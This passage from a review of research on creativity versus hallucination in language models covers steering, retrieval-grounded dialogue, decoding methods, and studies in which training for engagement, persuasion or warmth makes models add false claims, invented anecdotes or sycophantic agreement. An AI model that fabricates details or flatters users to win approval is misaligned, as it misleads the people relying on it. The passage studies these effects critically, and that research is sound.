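Results from two other tests fit this reading. In one, the model gives unusual uses for common objects, and in the other it gives words that are as unrelated as possible, so both tests reward avoiding obvious answers. Steering toward creativity raised Llama's score on the unusual-uses test from 19.3 to 28.6 and Qwen's score on the unrelated-words test from 68.1 to 73.7. Steering toward factuality lowered Qwen's unrelated-words score to 60.7.

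Schapiro and colleagues found that about a quarter of the words unmodified models produced on the unrelated-words test came from their ten most frequent words, and that words such as "galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" recurred across model families. Strengthening the creative weights and steering activations each made the word choices more varied. However, the effect of steering did not reliably transfer to longer tasks when people rated the results. Schapiro and colleagues derived their steering vector from word lists, while Glazer and colleagues derived theirs from stories, so there may be no single "creativity direction".

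If this reading is right, the direction resembles temperature but differs from it. Glazer and colleagues kept decoding fixed and describe it as deterministic for the quiz, so steering must have changed the model's top-ranked answer, which temperature cannot do.

Some of the sample corrections suggest the opposite, though. Before a component was removed, Qwen answered that the 2006 World Cup took place in Italy, which won it, and that Ralph Fiennes played Oskar Schindler in *Schindler's List*. Llama named the Runaways, Joan Jett's earlier band, as her backing group. These wrong answers are fairly obvious ones, and in each case the component seems to have favored something closely associated with the right answer over the answer itself. Loose association would also help a writer get from a petrol pump to an unexpected plot.

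Questions with a tempting wrong answer could distinguish between the two explanations, though a few selected examples can't. Steering toward creativity should make models better at these questions if the direction means "avoid the obvious", and worse if it means "follow loose associations".

Either explanation would give creativity and hallucination a common cause, but a fairly narrow one. A story made of unrelated sentences would get a high surprise score. A well-constructed plot or an apt metaphor might depend on quite different parts of the model.

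### Why fewer errors need not mean less creativity

The results from Banerjee and colleagues and from Glazer and colleagues are compatible because hallucinations have more than one cause. Steering away from creativity at the strongest setting reduced Llama's error rate from 49.8% to 45.8% and Qwen's from 55% to 50%, eliminating only 8 or 9% of the errors.

Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions wrong, 5 because of a mechanism that also makes its stories inventive and 45 because it doesn't know the answer. Weakening the mechanism would fix at most 5 errors and make the stories duller. Looking up the facts might fix 30 of the other 45 and need not affect the stories. Chain of Verification can also leave the mechanism intact, since the model drafts as before and checks for mistakes afterward.

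For the technology proposals that Yang and colleagues collected, the results depended heavily on the method. Adding reference text reduced both useful and defective answers, but a prompt with examples of good and bad answers cut GPT-4o's defective answers from 1.3% to 0.1% and raised its useful ones from 9.6% to 12.4%. This improvement may be exaggerated, because the system chose new examples partly by automatic scores like those used in the final evaluation.

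Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced defective answers in all six models tested. The share of useful answers rose from 13.4% to 17.0% in DeepSeek-V3, stayed at 52.6% in DeepSeek-R1, and fell by a percentage point or less in the other four.

Retrieval made Yang and colleagues' models more conservative but had no consistent effect on Banerjee and colleagues' programs. This may be because Yang and colleagues' reference text covered the science behind each problem, and a relevant passage can anchor a model to existing solutions more strongly than an irrelevant one. The form of the material may matter too. In *Building Bridges of Thought*, Su, Tsao and Chiang used knowledge graphs (networks of linked facts) to suggest new but grounded connections. They report more creative output with no loss of factual accuracy.

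Other methods aim to keep the output faithful to a source. *DeCoRe* (2025) masks a model's "retrieval heads", the attention heads that pick up information from the context, and compares the resulting predictions with the model's normal ones. It then favors the tokens that depend on those heads, and reports an 18.6% improvement in summarization. Such a method might not affect story writing, because a short story prompt contains little to copy, but it could also make the model stick too closely to the prompt's wording.

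### Separate modes for facts and invention

Glazer and colleagues call the trade-off a structural feature of current models but do not think it has to be permanent. They propose models with more distinct creative and factual modes. Such a model could route requests through different internal pathways, respond to cues in the prompt about which mode to use, or be trained with an objective that discourages overlap between the two modes. They have not built one, and results from two mid-sized models answering short quiz questions are weak evidence about what larger models would need.

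Schapiro and colleagues suggest dividing the work between several prompts or models, so that one step generates ideas and another selects among them. This requires no new architecture, and Chain of Verification already works roughly this way.

Switching between creative and factual modes for each request would be easy when one user wants a fairy tale and another wants a drug dose. A lively biography needs both modes in the same sentence, because the phrasing can vary but the birth year must be correct. Decoding methods that lower the temperature only at factual tokens attempt this, but their gains have been small so far.

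## Dialogue: engaging replies and story-like hallucinations

A sentence in a conversation, like one in a biography, can need to be both lively and accurate. Chatbot replies that recite an encyclopedia are dull, but freer replies may include made-up details. In dialogue research, people have rated both how engaging a system's replies are and how often it hallucinates. These ratings are the most direct evidence so far on whether engaging text tends to contain unsupported detail.

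### Answering from a supplied passage

In knowledge-grounded dialogue, a system receives the conversation so far and a passage, usually from Wikipedia, on which it must base its reply. In *FAITHDIAL*, Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2022) call a reply faithful only if the passage entails it, meaning that the reply cannot be false if the passage is true. A reply that adds a personal opinion or a correct fact from another source is therefore not faithful.

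Much of the research uses Wizard of Wikipedia, a collection of 22,311 conversations between paid workers. One worker played a curious "apprentice" and the other a "wizard" who could consult Wikipedia. The wizards were often chatty. One recalled watching the San Antonio Spurs from box seats that belonged to a girlfriend's father. The story may well be true, but the Wikipedia passage about the Spurs doesn't support it. A chatbot trained on these conversations learns to tell similar stories about itself, which cannot be true.

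Suppose a user wants to try baking sourdough, and the passage says only that a starter, a mixture of flour and water containing wild yeast and bacteria, makes the bread rise. A model might reply, "My grandmother kept her starter in a chipped blue jar. I burned my first three loaves in her oven! What made you want to try?" The jar and the burnt loaves make the reply vivid, and the question invites an answer, but the passage supports none of the reply's claims.

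Training on anecdotal conversations, or later training for audience approval, could make such a reply the most probable one. But its closing question contains no factual claim, so a faithful reply can keep it: "Wild yeast and bacteria in the starter make the bread rise. What made you want to try?" This version is less vivid but still inviting, so raters need to judge engagement and hallucination separately.

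### Searching Wikipedia before replying

*Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (Shuster, Poff and colleagues, 2021) compared BART-Large, a 400-million-parameter model, without retrieval to versions that first retrieved passages from Wikipedia.

Researchers from the same lab judged 100 replies per system, on topics that were not in the training conversations. They said whether each reply engaged them and made them want to continue the conversation. In a separate question, they said whether any of it was factually incorrect or a mixture of ideas:

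| System | Passages | Engaging | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 0 | 85.5% | 68.2% |
| RAG-Sequence | 5 | 71.2% | 9.6% |
| RAG-Token | 5 | 77.4% | 17.0% |
| RAG-Token | 25 | 81.9% | 21.5% |
| RAG-Turn | 5 | 85.0% | 21.0% |
| FiD-RAG | 5 | 78.0% | 7.9% |
| FiD-RAG | 25 | 81.4% | 19.8% |

The systems differ in how they combine passages. RAG-Sequence bases each candidate reply on a single passage, while RAG-Token can draw on a different passage for each token. FiD-RAG reads all the passages together. RAG-Turn searches separately for different turns of the conversation. People rated two versions of RAG-Turn, and the table shows the more engaging one.

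RAG-Turn was as engaging as the original model and hallucinated less than a third as often, so most of the original model's errors did not make it more engaging. Shuster and colleagues conclude that factual accuracy does not seem to harm conversational ability. That slightly overstates how well the other systems did. RAG-Sequence was 14 points less engaging than the original, a larger gap than chance would usually produce with 100 replies. The researchers attribute such drops to replies that stick too closely to the retrieved text.

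The systems that search also show signs of a trade-off. Across the eight that people rated, the correlation between engagement and hallucination is 0.66, although eight systems are too few to rule out chance. Retrieving 25 passages instead of 5 increased both engagement and hallucination for RAG-Token and FiD-RAG. Engagement rose by only 3 to 5 points, while FiD-RAG's hallucination rate more than doubled.

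Whether raters mark a reply as a hallucination also depends on how the question is worded. When asked about a favorite Elvis Presley song, the model without search chose "Love Me Do", a Beatles song from 1962, and dated it to 1999. FiD-RAG replied that it really liked "Heartbreak Hotel", a number one hit from 1956. The facts about the song are right, but the system has no favorite song. Raters looking for factual errors could easily let that remark pass, but it is a hallucination under Dziri and colleagues' definition. Friendly inventions like this one may account for some of the engagement that remained when search was added.

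Shuster and colleagues also tested decoding methods, automatically scoring replies by how many words they shared with the passage the human wizard had used. One system with search scored 26.5 with beam search, 24.0 with top-p sampling at p = 0.3 and 19.3 at p = 0.9. The model without search scored 17.6 with beam search, so sampling at p = 0.9 lost most of the gain from search. Some of this loss may be harmless, since a looser paraphrase also shares fewer words with the passage. People did not rate engagement at each setting, so the comparison does not test whether varied sampling makes dialogue more engaging.

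### Switching off personal remarks

A search step supplies facts, but a model can still generate stories about itself. Rashkin, Reitter and colleagues (2021), in *Increasing Faithfulness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue with Controllable Features*, treated such stories as a style that a model can learn to turn off. They found the first person in 44% of the wizards' training replies and in about 49% of the replies generated by T5, a Google language model trained on them.

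Their method adds three tags to the model's input during training, so that the model learns what kind of reply goes with each tag. The tags record whether the reply uses first-person words such as "I", whether a high, medium or low share of its words appears in the passage, and whether another model classifies it as entailed by the passage. When generating replies, the model always receives the tags for no first person, high overlap and entailment. A second method, resampling, draws up to ten replies and stops at the first that meets all three conditions.

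Three people rated each of 100 replies per version on a scale from 1 to 5. Relevance means that the reply follows naturally from the previous message, and objectivity means that it contains only factual information:

| Version of T5 | Relevance | Faithfulness | Objectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 4.84 | 3.66 | 2.82 |
| Tags | 4.66 | 4.64 | 4.53 |
| Resampling | 4.77 | 4.14 | 3.82 |
| Tags and resampling | 4.82 | 4.42 | 4.30 |

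The tags raised faithfulness by almost one point and lowered relevance by 0.18. Adding resampling restored nearly all of the lost relevance but reduced faithfulness somewhat. One exchange illustrates the drop in relevance. After hearing that the other speaker rode a unicycle, a user replied that even riding a bike is hard without a sense of balance. GPT-2 with the tags answered that people also use unicycles for activities similar to mountain biking. The passage supports this answer, but the answer ignores what the user just said. Without the tags, GPT-2 began "yeah i understand that", which is more sympathetic but has no support in the passage.

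Dziri and colleagues tested the same tags and also measured engagement, which Rashkin and colleagues had not. For T5 trained on the wizards' conversations, using the tags to switch off the chatty style cut hallucination from 55.8% to 44.2%, but it also lowered engagingness from 1.72 to 1.33 on a four-point scale. Cooperativeness, which includes whether a reply fits the previous turn, fell from 2.97 to 1.97.

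### Rewriting the training conversations

Dziri and colleagues instead corrected the conversations. By their definition, 71% of the wizards' replies contained hallucinations and only 21% were faithful. Paid workers rewrote about 85% of the replies to produce a new dataset, FaithDial. The workers had to remove unsupported content, paraphrase the passage instead of copying it, admit when it did not answer the question, and keep the conversation going. In a check of 500 rewritten replies, 94.4% were faithful.

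In one conversation, a user who is afraid of sharks asks whether the wizard surfs. The original wizard loves surfing and later mentions "a little hidden cove near me that has great waves". The rewritten wizard says that it is a bot and can't surf, sympathizes with the fear of sharks, and explains how a surfer rides a wave toward the shore. Later it suggests lakes and rivers instead of the ocean, which helps this user more than a cove that doesn't exist.

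The researchers trained T5 on the original conversations and on FaithDial, then had three people judge each of 200 replies per version. They repeated the comparison on three other sets of conversations. In each row, the original version learned from uncorrected conversations, which came from Wizard of Wikipedia in the first two rows and from the named dataset in the others:

| Test conversations | Hallucinated: original | Hallucinated: FaithDial | Engagingness: original | Engagingness: FaithDial |
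|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | 55.8% | 23.2% | 1.72 | 2.33 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 48.0% | 24.2% | 1.39 | 2.78 |
| CMU-DoG (films) | 68.4% | 48.4% | 1.57 | 2.14 |
| TopicalChat | 71.4% | 41.0% | 2.56 | 2.20 |

Hallucination fell in all four cases. Engagingness rose in three but fell for TopicalChat, so more faithful training does not always make replies more engaging. (The paper's text says engagingness also fell for CMU-DoG, but its figures show a rise.)

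A version of T5 that was further trained to tell faithful replies from altered, unfaithful ones did best on the FaithDial conversations. It hallucinated in 19.9% of its replies and scored 2.60 for engagingness.

The improvement probably comes from FaithDial's examples of replies that are both faithful and lively. In the original conversations, nearly all the faithful replies just gave information, so a model trained on them could learn that the only alternative to making things up was to recite facts. The rewritten replies often added a follow-up question, an acknowledgment of what the user had said, or an opinion that the passage supported.

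However, the raters scored engagingness only for replies they had already judged faithful. The experiment therefore leaves out replies like the one about the hidden cove, which might be engaging because they are invented. For the first row of the table, the published rates imply that the engagingness scores cover about 35% of the original version's replies and 70% of the FaithDial version's.

Suppose hallucinated replies from both versions would have received the same average score. The two versions would then be equally engaging overall if that score were about 3.0 out of 4. This is well above the score for faithful replies from either version, but a good anecdote followed by a question might reach it. The ratings show that corrected training makes faithful replies more engaging, but not that users would find the whole conversation more engaging.

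### Combining two predictions at each token

Retraining is impractical for many users of large models. Yang, Si and Lin (2025), in *Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models*, instead changed how a finished model chooses its words. By "expressiveness" they mean natural, varied and interactive language that uses the passage without copying it. Their method, Collaborative Decoding or CoDe, runs the model twice for every token, once with the passage and once without it. The run without the passage tends to sound more conversational, and the run with it is more faithful. CoDe blends the two sets of scores:

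$$p=\text{softmax}\big(\alpha\,s_{\text{with}}+(1-\alpha)\,s_{\text{without}}\big)$$

The weight α changes from token to token:

$$\alpha=\frac{\delta\,C_{\text{with}}}{C_{\text{without}}+\delta\,C_{\text{with}}}$$

Here *C* is the model's confidence in each run, the square root of the top token's probability divided by the entropy of the distribution. It is higher when the distribution is more peaked. The factor δ is at least 3 and grows as the two distributions move apart, so the passage gets more weight when it conflicts with the model's memory. If *C* is equal in both runs, the run with the passage gets at least 75% of the weight.

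CoDe then rescores the four most probable tokens. Each token's new score is 0.4 times its blended probability, plus 0.3 times the sum of two measures of its connection to the passage. The first measure is the similarity between the model's internal representations of the token and of words in the passage. The second is how strongly the model's attention links them. CoDe picks the token with the highest score, without random sampling.

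In one of the paper's examples, the passage says Michael Jordan played 15 seasons, but the model's training favors 14. Suppose these are the only two candidates, and 15 has a probability of 60% with the passage and 20% without it. The formula gives an α of about 0.71, and the blended probability of 15 is 47%, so 14 is still slightly more likely. The second step corrects this if the two passage measures for 15 add up to at least 0.08 more than those for 14, which is likely because 15 appears in the passage.

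These are the automatic scores for Meta's Llama2-7B-chat on FaithDial. A judge model decided whether replies were faithful. Diversity combines the shares of distinct sequences of one to four words. The last column measures how far a reply uses the passage's words without copying long stretches:

| Decoding method | Faithful replies | Diversity | Use without copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 86.9% | 31.4 | 30.0 |
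| Beam search | 89.3% | 30.8 | 25.6 |
| Top-p 0.9 | 79.7% | 35.6 | 34.3 |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 75.3% | 36.2 | 34.5 |
| Context-aware decoding | 90.4% | 29.2 | 21.7 |
| CoDe | 90.8% | 35.6 | 29.9 |

Sampling again made the text more varied and less faithful. CoDe was as varied as top-p sampling and more faithful than greedy decoding, though it copied more from the passage than the sampling methods did. Context-aware decoding also runs the model with and without the passage, but amplifies the difference between the two predictions instead of blending them. Its replies were almost as faithful as CoDe's but much more repetitive.

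Sampling reduced faithfulness less in larger models, which leaves less for a method like CoDe to fix. With Qwen2.5, switching from greedy decoding to top-k lowered the share of faithful replies by 5.1 percentage points in the 3-billion-parameter model, 2.5 in the 7-billion model and 0.3 in the 14-billion model.

CoDe improves the balance between faithfulness and expressiveness, but a trade-off remains. When Yang and colleagues left out the second step, the score for use without copying rose from 29.9 to 33.9, but the share of faithful replies fell from 90.8% to 85.5%.

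Five people also compared replies to 200 FaithDial conversations, choosing the better of two or calling them similar. For faithfulness, they preferred CoDe to every other method tested. For naturalness, they chose it 1.5 times as often as greedy decoding and 1.9 times as often as top-p. They also judged which reply delivered knowledge interestingly and encouraged them to keep interacting. This criterion mainly measures engagement, though it is labelled "creativity" in the main results and "engagingness" in part of the appendix. On it, raters chose CoDe 1.25 times as often as greedy decoding and 5.5 times as often as context-aware decoding.

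These ratios ignore ties, so the lead over greedy decoding could be small. If 55% of the comparisons were ties, a ratio of 1.25 would mean that CoDe won 25% and lost 20%. The large lead over context-aware decoding is more informative. Both methods start from the same two predictions and produce faithful replies at nearly the same rate, so faithfulness did not determine how engaging the replies were.

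One published example is less favorable to CoDe. A user asks for Madonna's most famous songs, but the passage lists only albums. CoDe names four albums and asks which song the user likes most. Top-p names "Like a Virgin", "Material Girl", "American Pie" and "Hung Up", all of which Madonna recorded. The researchers count this against top-p because the songs cannot be verified from the passage. That is correct by their definition, but the user wanted songs and would probably prefer the unfaithful answer.

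The prompt's instructions were also inconsistent with its sample replies. The instructions required the model to be faithful to the passage, but one sample reply, to a passage about ancient washing habits, began "I love taking showers!" Every decoding method received sample replies of this kind, so the comparison between methods is fair. But the rated replies may have contained more invented personal remarks than a stricter prompt would have produced.

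### Whether hallucinated replies are more like stories

Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024) argue in *Confabulation* that hallucination has some value. People often fill gaps in their knowledge with plausible stories, and research on communication suggests that stories can make information more persuasive and easier to understand. If a model's hallucinations work similarly, eliminating them might also remove a useful ability to tell stories. The researchers tested one part of this argument, that hallucinated replies are more story-like than truthful ones.

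A classifier trained on Reddit texts that experts had labeled as stories or non-stories scored the replies. The score is the classifier's estimate, from 0 to 1, of the probability that a reply is a story, so a reply that scores 0.8 does not necessarily contain twice as much story as one that scores 0.4. In tests, classifiers of this kind ranked a story above a non-story 81 to 85% of the time.

Sui and colleagues applied it to three datasets. From FaithDial they took the wizards' original replies, before any rewriting. BEGIN, a smaller set, mixes replies from people and from older models such as GPT-2. HaluEval pairs hallucinated replies from ChatGPT with correct ones. The last column converts the gap between the averages into the chance that a random hallucinated reply scores higher than a random truthful one, assuming that the scores follow bell curves:

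| Dataset | Hallucinated | Truthful | Chance that the hallucinated reply scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial (original replies) | 0.620 | 0.518 | 65% |
| BEGIN | 0.658 | 0.561 | 64% |
| HaluEval | 0.655 | 0.638 | 53% |

The difference is moderate in the first two datasets and close to zero in HaluEval, where chance would give 50%. A quarter of HaluEval's truthful replies scored above 0.768 and a quarter of its hallucinated replies scored above 0.759, so at the high end the truthful replies were, if anything, slightly more story-like.

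The FaithDial result doesn't directly support a claim about language models, because people wrote all the replies in this comparison. It shows that human wizards' replies were more story-like when they departed from the passage. HaluEval is the only one of the three datasets in which a language model produced all the hallucinations, and it has the smallest difference. BEGIN gives the claim some support because it includes model-written replies, but the published averages do not separate those from the human-written ones.

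Some of the difference also comes from how hallucination is defined. FaithDial counts a personal experience as a hallucination if the passage does not support it, even when a person really had the experience. A classifier trained on Reddit stories should also recognize personal experiences, so the wizard's evening at the basketball game would probably score high, though nobody has shown that it was false.

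Sui and colleagues also used logistic regression, which estimates how the probability of a yes-or-no outcome changes with a score. If *x* is a reply's story score, their model is

$$P(\text{hallucinated})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(0.368+0.631x)}}$$

The effect is statistically significant, but with 43,842 replies even a very small effect can be. The formula gives a 66.7% chance of hallucination at a story score of 0.518, FaithDial's average for truthful replies, and 68.1% at 0.620, the average for hallucinated replies. The story score therefore barely helps to predict whether a reply is hallucinated. The log-likelihood in the paper implies a pseudo R² of about 0.002, where 0 means the score doesn't help and 1 means perfect prediction.

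The regression may understate the link within FaithDial. The paper describes it as covering FaithDial and BEGIN, but the number of replies matches all three datasets combined. Pooling them hides part of the difference within each, because HaluEval's truthful replies score higher on average than FaithDial's hallucinated ones. Those HaluEval replies also show that a reply can be both story-like and truthful, which weakens the case for keeping hallucinations for the sake of storytelling.

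A second regression tested whether story-like replies are also more coherent, using scores from a model trained to recognize incoherent dialogue. Predicted coherence rises from 0.61 at the bottom of the story scale to 0.69 at the top. The pseudo R² is 0.004, so the story score explains almost none of the variation in coherence. Sui and colleagues treat the association as support for their argument but do not claim that storytelling causes coherence.

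No one rated how engaging these replies were. The researchers acknowledge this and say they plan experiments to test whether people benefit more from story-like hallucinations than from plainer factual replies. A fair comparison would also include story-like replies that are true. For the sourdough question, a chatbot given a passage from a real baker's memoir could tell a story about burnt loaves and name the baker. If raters liked that reply as much as the one about the imaginary grandmother, the story's appeal would not depend on its being made up.

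## Social-media posts and sales pitches: training a model to win an audience

In the dialogue studies, people rated replies from finished systems. An audience can also shape the system itself, if a developer trains a model to write more of whatever the audience chose. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether such training makes a model less truthful. (In a 2014 essay by Scott Alexander, "Moloch" stands for competition that leaves everyone worse off.)

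### Two drafts and twenty readers

El and Zou trained two open 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote social-media posts about news articles, sales pitches for electronic products on Amazon, and campaign speeches for real candidates. Each text had to follow a source, such as the article or the product description. For the posts, El and Zou prompted the models to get as many likes as possible "while staying faithful to the facts", and they included similar conditions in the other two prompts.

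Training worked as follows:

1. The model writes two drafts from the same source, with some reasoning before each.
2. GPT-4o mini plays 20 readers, who comment on the drafts and each pick one. The readers' personas are short biographies of characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.
3. Training makes the majority's choice more probable, along with the reasoning that led to it.

This is called rejection fine-tuning. A second version, called text feedback, also trains the model to predict the readers' comments. Each task had 1,024 sources for training and another 1,024 for testing.

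Random sampling makes the drafts differ, and the readers decide which differences spread. Suppose 2% of drafts contain an invented number. In 3.9% of pairs, exactly one draft will contain one. If each reader independently has a 55% chance of preferring that draft, it wins about 67% of the majority votes, and 2.7% of the winning drafts contain an invented number. If it won every time, the share would be only 4%. One round of choosing between two drafts can at most double a rare trait among the winners, although a model trained on them may learn a broader habit and exceed that limit.

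### More likes, with and without more invented numbers

El and Zou ran everything twice. In the second run, simple demographic profiles (age, sex, education, income, and city or country) replaced the biographies. The win rate is how often simulated readers preferred the trained model's post to the untrained model's, so 50% means no improvement. The last two columns show the share of posts that another model, GPT-4o, flagged for "disinformation":

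| Readers | Model and training | Win rate | Flagged before | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 55.4% | 1.66% | 3.97% |
| Biographies | Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Biographies | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 52.8% | 7.78% | 6.64% |
| Biographies | Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Demographics | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | 2.70% | 2.38% |
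| Demographics | Qwen, text feedback | 55.7% | 2.70% | 4.79% |
| Demographics | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 55.1% | 5.86% | 4.39% |
| Demographics | Llama, text feedback | 55.8% | 5.86% | 5.66% |

The paper's best-known result, a 7.5% boost in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation, comes from the second row. The engagement figure is in percentage points above an even split. The disinformation figure is a relative increase from a very low starting rate, from about 17 flagged posts out of 1,024 to about 49. That is a real deterioration, but about 95% of the trained model's posts still passed.

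Llama also became more engaging, but its flagged posts fell from about 80 to 57. Engagement rose in all eight rows of the table, while disinformation rose in three and fell in five. So training for engagement can increase falsehood without a change in temperature, but it does not always do so.

The "before" columns also give a rough idea of the noise. Neither audience has influenced a model before training, so its rate should be the same in both halves of the table, but Qwen's two rates differ by 1 point and Llama's by 1.9. Llama's 2.3-point fall with text feedback is hardly bigger than its 1.9-point difference, so it is weak evidence that training made Llama more truthful. Qwen's rise with text feedback is more convincing, because it appeared with both audiences and ended at 4.79% each time.

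To measure "disinformation," GPT-4o checked for any number or quantitative claim missing from the source. This tests faithfulness to the source, and only for numbers. The label is misleading because the check would miss a made-up quotation but flag a correct figure taken from another source.

One of the articles reported that a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, had killed at least 78 people. The untrained model gave no figures. After rejection fine-tuning it correctly gave 78 deaths, and after text feedback it gave 80. This example suggests a fairly innocent explanation for some of Qwen's increase. If readers like specific figures, a trained model will include more of them, and more will be wrong even if the error rate per figure stays the same. El and Zou don't report how many figures the posts contained, so this explanation is untested.

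They checked the judge, GPT-4o, against human labels on 20 examples of each kind of misbehavior. It agreed with people on 18 of the 20 social-media posts. But half of those examples contained the misbehavior, whereas GPT-4o flagged fewer than one post in ten in the experiment. When so few posts are flagged, even rare false alarms matter. If GPT-4o wrongly flagged 1% of clean posts, that would account for about 10 of the 17 posts it flagged from the untrained Qwen.

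Invented numbers also can't explain most of Qwen's 7.5-point gain in win rate. The judge flagged only 4.79% of posts. Even if every flagged post won its contest, when it would otherwise have won half the time, this would add only 2.4 points.

### Sales pitches and human buyers

For sales, the judge looked for misrepresentation, such as a pitch that described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. With the biographical readers, Llama's win rate reached 56.3% after rejection fine-tuning and 55.9% after text feedback, while its misrepresentation rate rose from 2.28% to 2.41% and 2.60%, respectively. Qwen's sales barely improved, with win rates of 50.1% and 50.5%, but its misrepresentation rate still rose from 0.91% to 1.43% and 1.27%.

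These increases amount to one to five pitches in 1,024. When GPT-4o judged the untrained Llama's pitches three times, it flagged 1.76% in one run and 2.54% in the other two, so its judgments of the same pitches varied by more than the effect of training.

The paper's abstract makes the sales result look worse by pairing a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but the sales gain comes from rejection fine-tuning, which increased misrepresentation by only 5.7%, while the 14.0% rise comes from text feedback. The election figures combine two models. The 4.9% gain in votes is Llama's, while the 22.3% rise in disinformation is Qwen's, and Qwen gained only 2.4 points in votes with the same training. The most consistent change in the speeches was in style, with populist phrases such as "take back" becoming more common for both models, both methods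 and both audiences.

El and Zou also tested Llama's pitches on people. For each of 49 products, participants compared a pitch from before training with text feedback to one from after, and chose the one that would make them more likely to buy. They picked the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, which is encouragingly close to the 55.9% from simulated shoppers. However, El and Zou's *p*-value of 0.00016 overstates the evidence because it treats all the choices as independent, when only 38 people made them and each pair of pitches received about 19 votes.

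The human test shows that people like the trained model's pitches, but it doesn't show whether they like its misrepresentations, because at a rate of 2.6%, only one or two of the 49 trained pitches would contain any. No people judged the social-media posts.

### Choosing the most persuasive of a dozen replies

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested selection on a much larger human audience in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with language models meant to change their minds. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. Persuasion differs from engagement, but the two probably overlap here, since participants stayed for seven turns on average when they needed only two to be paid.

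The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot sampled at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. The model that wrote the replies stayed the same, so any change came from selection alone.

With two open Llama models, selection moved opinions by a further 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. With commercial models such as GPT-4.5, it moved opinions by only about 0.6 points more. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' replies were too similar to one another for selection to make much difference. If so, the loss of variety that post-training causes in stories also limits how far an audience can steer a model by choosing among its samples.

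Training Llama models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier dialogues instead raised the accuracy of their claims by 4.9 points, but did not make the models significantly more persuasive. The method is similar to El and Zou's rejection fine-tuning, and this is another case where training on an audience's favorites did not increase falsehood.

The prompt had a larger effect than selection. Chatbots told to use facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for those told only to be persuasive. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation with the facts-and-evidence prompt and fewer than 10 with other prompts, but the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. A model with web search checked the claims, and its accuracy scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

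People seem to have been persuaded by the amount of detail, whether or not it was true, and falsehood seems to have been a side effect of making more claims. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to use fabricated information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 points, but it became no more persuasive. Across all the experimental conditions, the number of false claims did not predict persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. These results fit the calculation for Qwen's posts, where invented numbers could explain only a small part of the gain.

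The side effect can still be large. In the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training, chatbots made 22.1 claims per conversation, and 29.7% of them, or between six and seven, were inaccurate. The average conversation had 5.6 claims, of which about one was false.

### Training for a warm tone

Developers also give chatbots a friendly manner to make them more appealing. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested how this affects accuracy. They had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations to sound like a close friend while keeping the facts unchanged. They then trained five models, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies.

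The warm models made more errors on all four sets of questions:

| Questions | Rise in error rate |
|---|---|
| Medical exam questions (MedQA) | 8.6 points |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 8.4 points |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 points |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 4.9 points |

The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. The warm models' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average, 11.9 points higher when the user mentioned feeling sad, and 11 points higher when the user stated a wrong belief.

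Sampling can't explain the difference. An earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), gives a single temperature of 0.8 for these questions. In one of its sample answers, a warm Qwen model correctly says that the fashion designer Yves Saint Laurent was born in Algeria, then adds the "fun fact" that his family moved to France when he was six months old. He actually grew up in Algeria and left for Paris in his late teens. Like the imaginary grandmother's sourdough starter, the false detail makes the answer friendlier.

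Any further training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, direct style. The changes in error rate ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, and the cold models generally made fewer errors than the warm ones. This suggests that the warm style, rather than further training in itself, caused the warm models' extra errors.

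Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, disagree. They trained three models on 15,870 conversations from the same kind of source, with either the original replies or warm rewrites. These are the shares of correct answers:

| Model | Trivia: before | Trivia: original replies | Trivia: warm replies | Misconceptions: before | Misconceptions: original replies | Misconceptions: warm replies |
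|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 64% | 60% | 74% | 65% | 65% |
| Qwen3 8B | 54% | 49% | 45% | 82% | 73% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49% | 35% | 44% | 73% | 70% | 71% |

Accuracy fell even without a change in tone, and warm replies did not consistently lower it further. Shi and colleagues attribute the drop to the mismatch between long, chatty training conversations and short factual tests.

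The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to, because Shi and colleagues tested misconceptions with two-option questions, while Ibrahim and colleagues let the models answer freely. In Ibrahim and colleagues' multiple-choice test of general knowledge, four of the five warm models also did about as well as the originals. A friendly manner can do more harm in a free answer, where the model can soften a correction or add a fun fact. On trivia, which both studies tested with free answers, warm replies lowered Llama's and Qwen's scores by 4 points more than the original replies did, though the reverse was true for DeepSeek.

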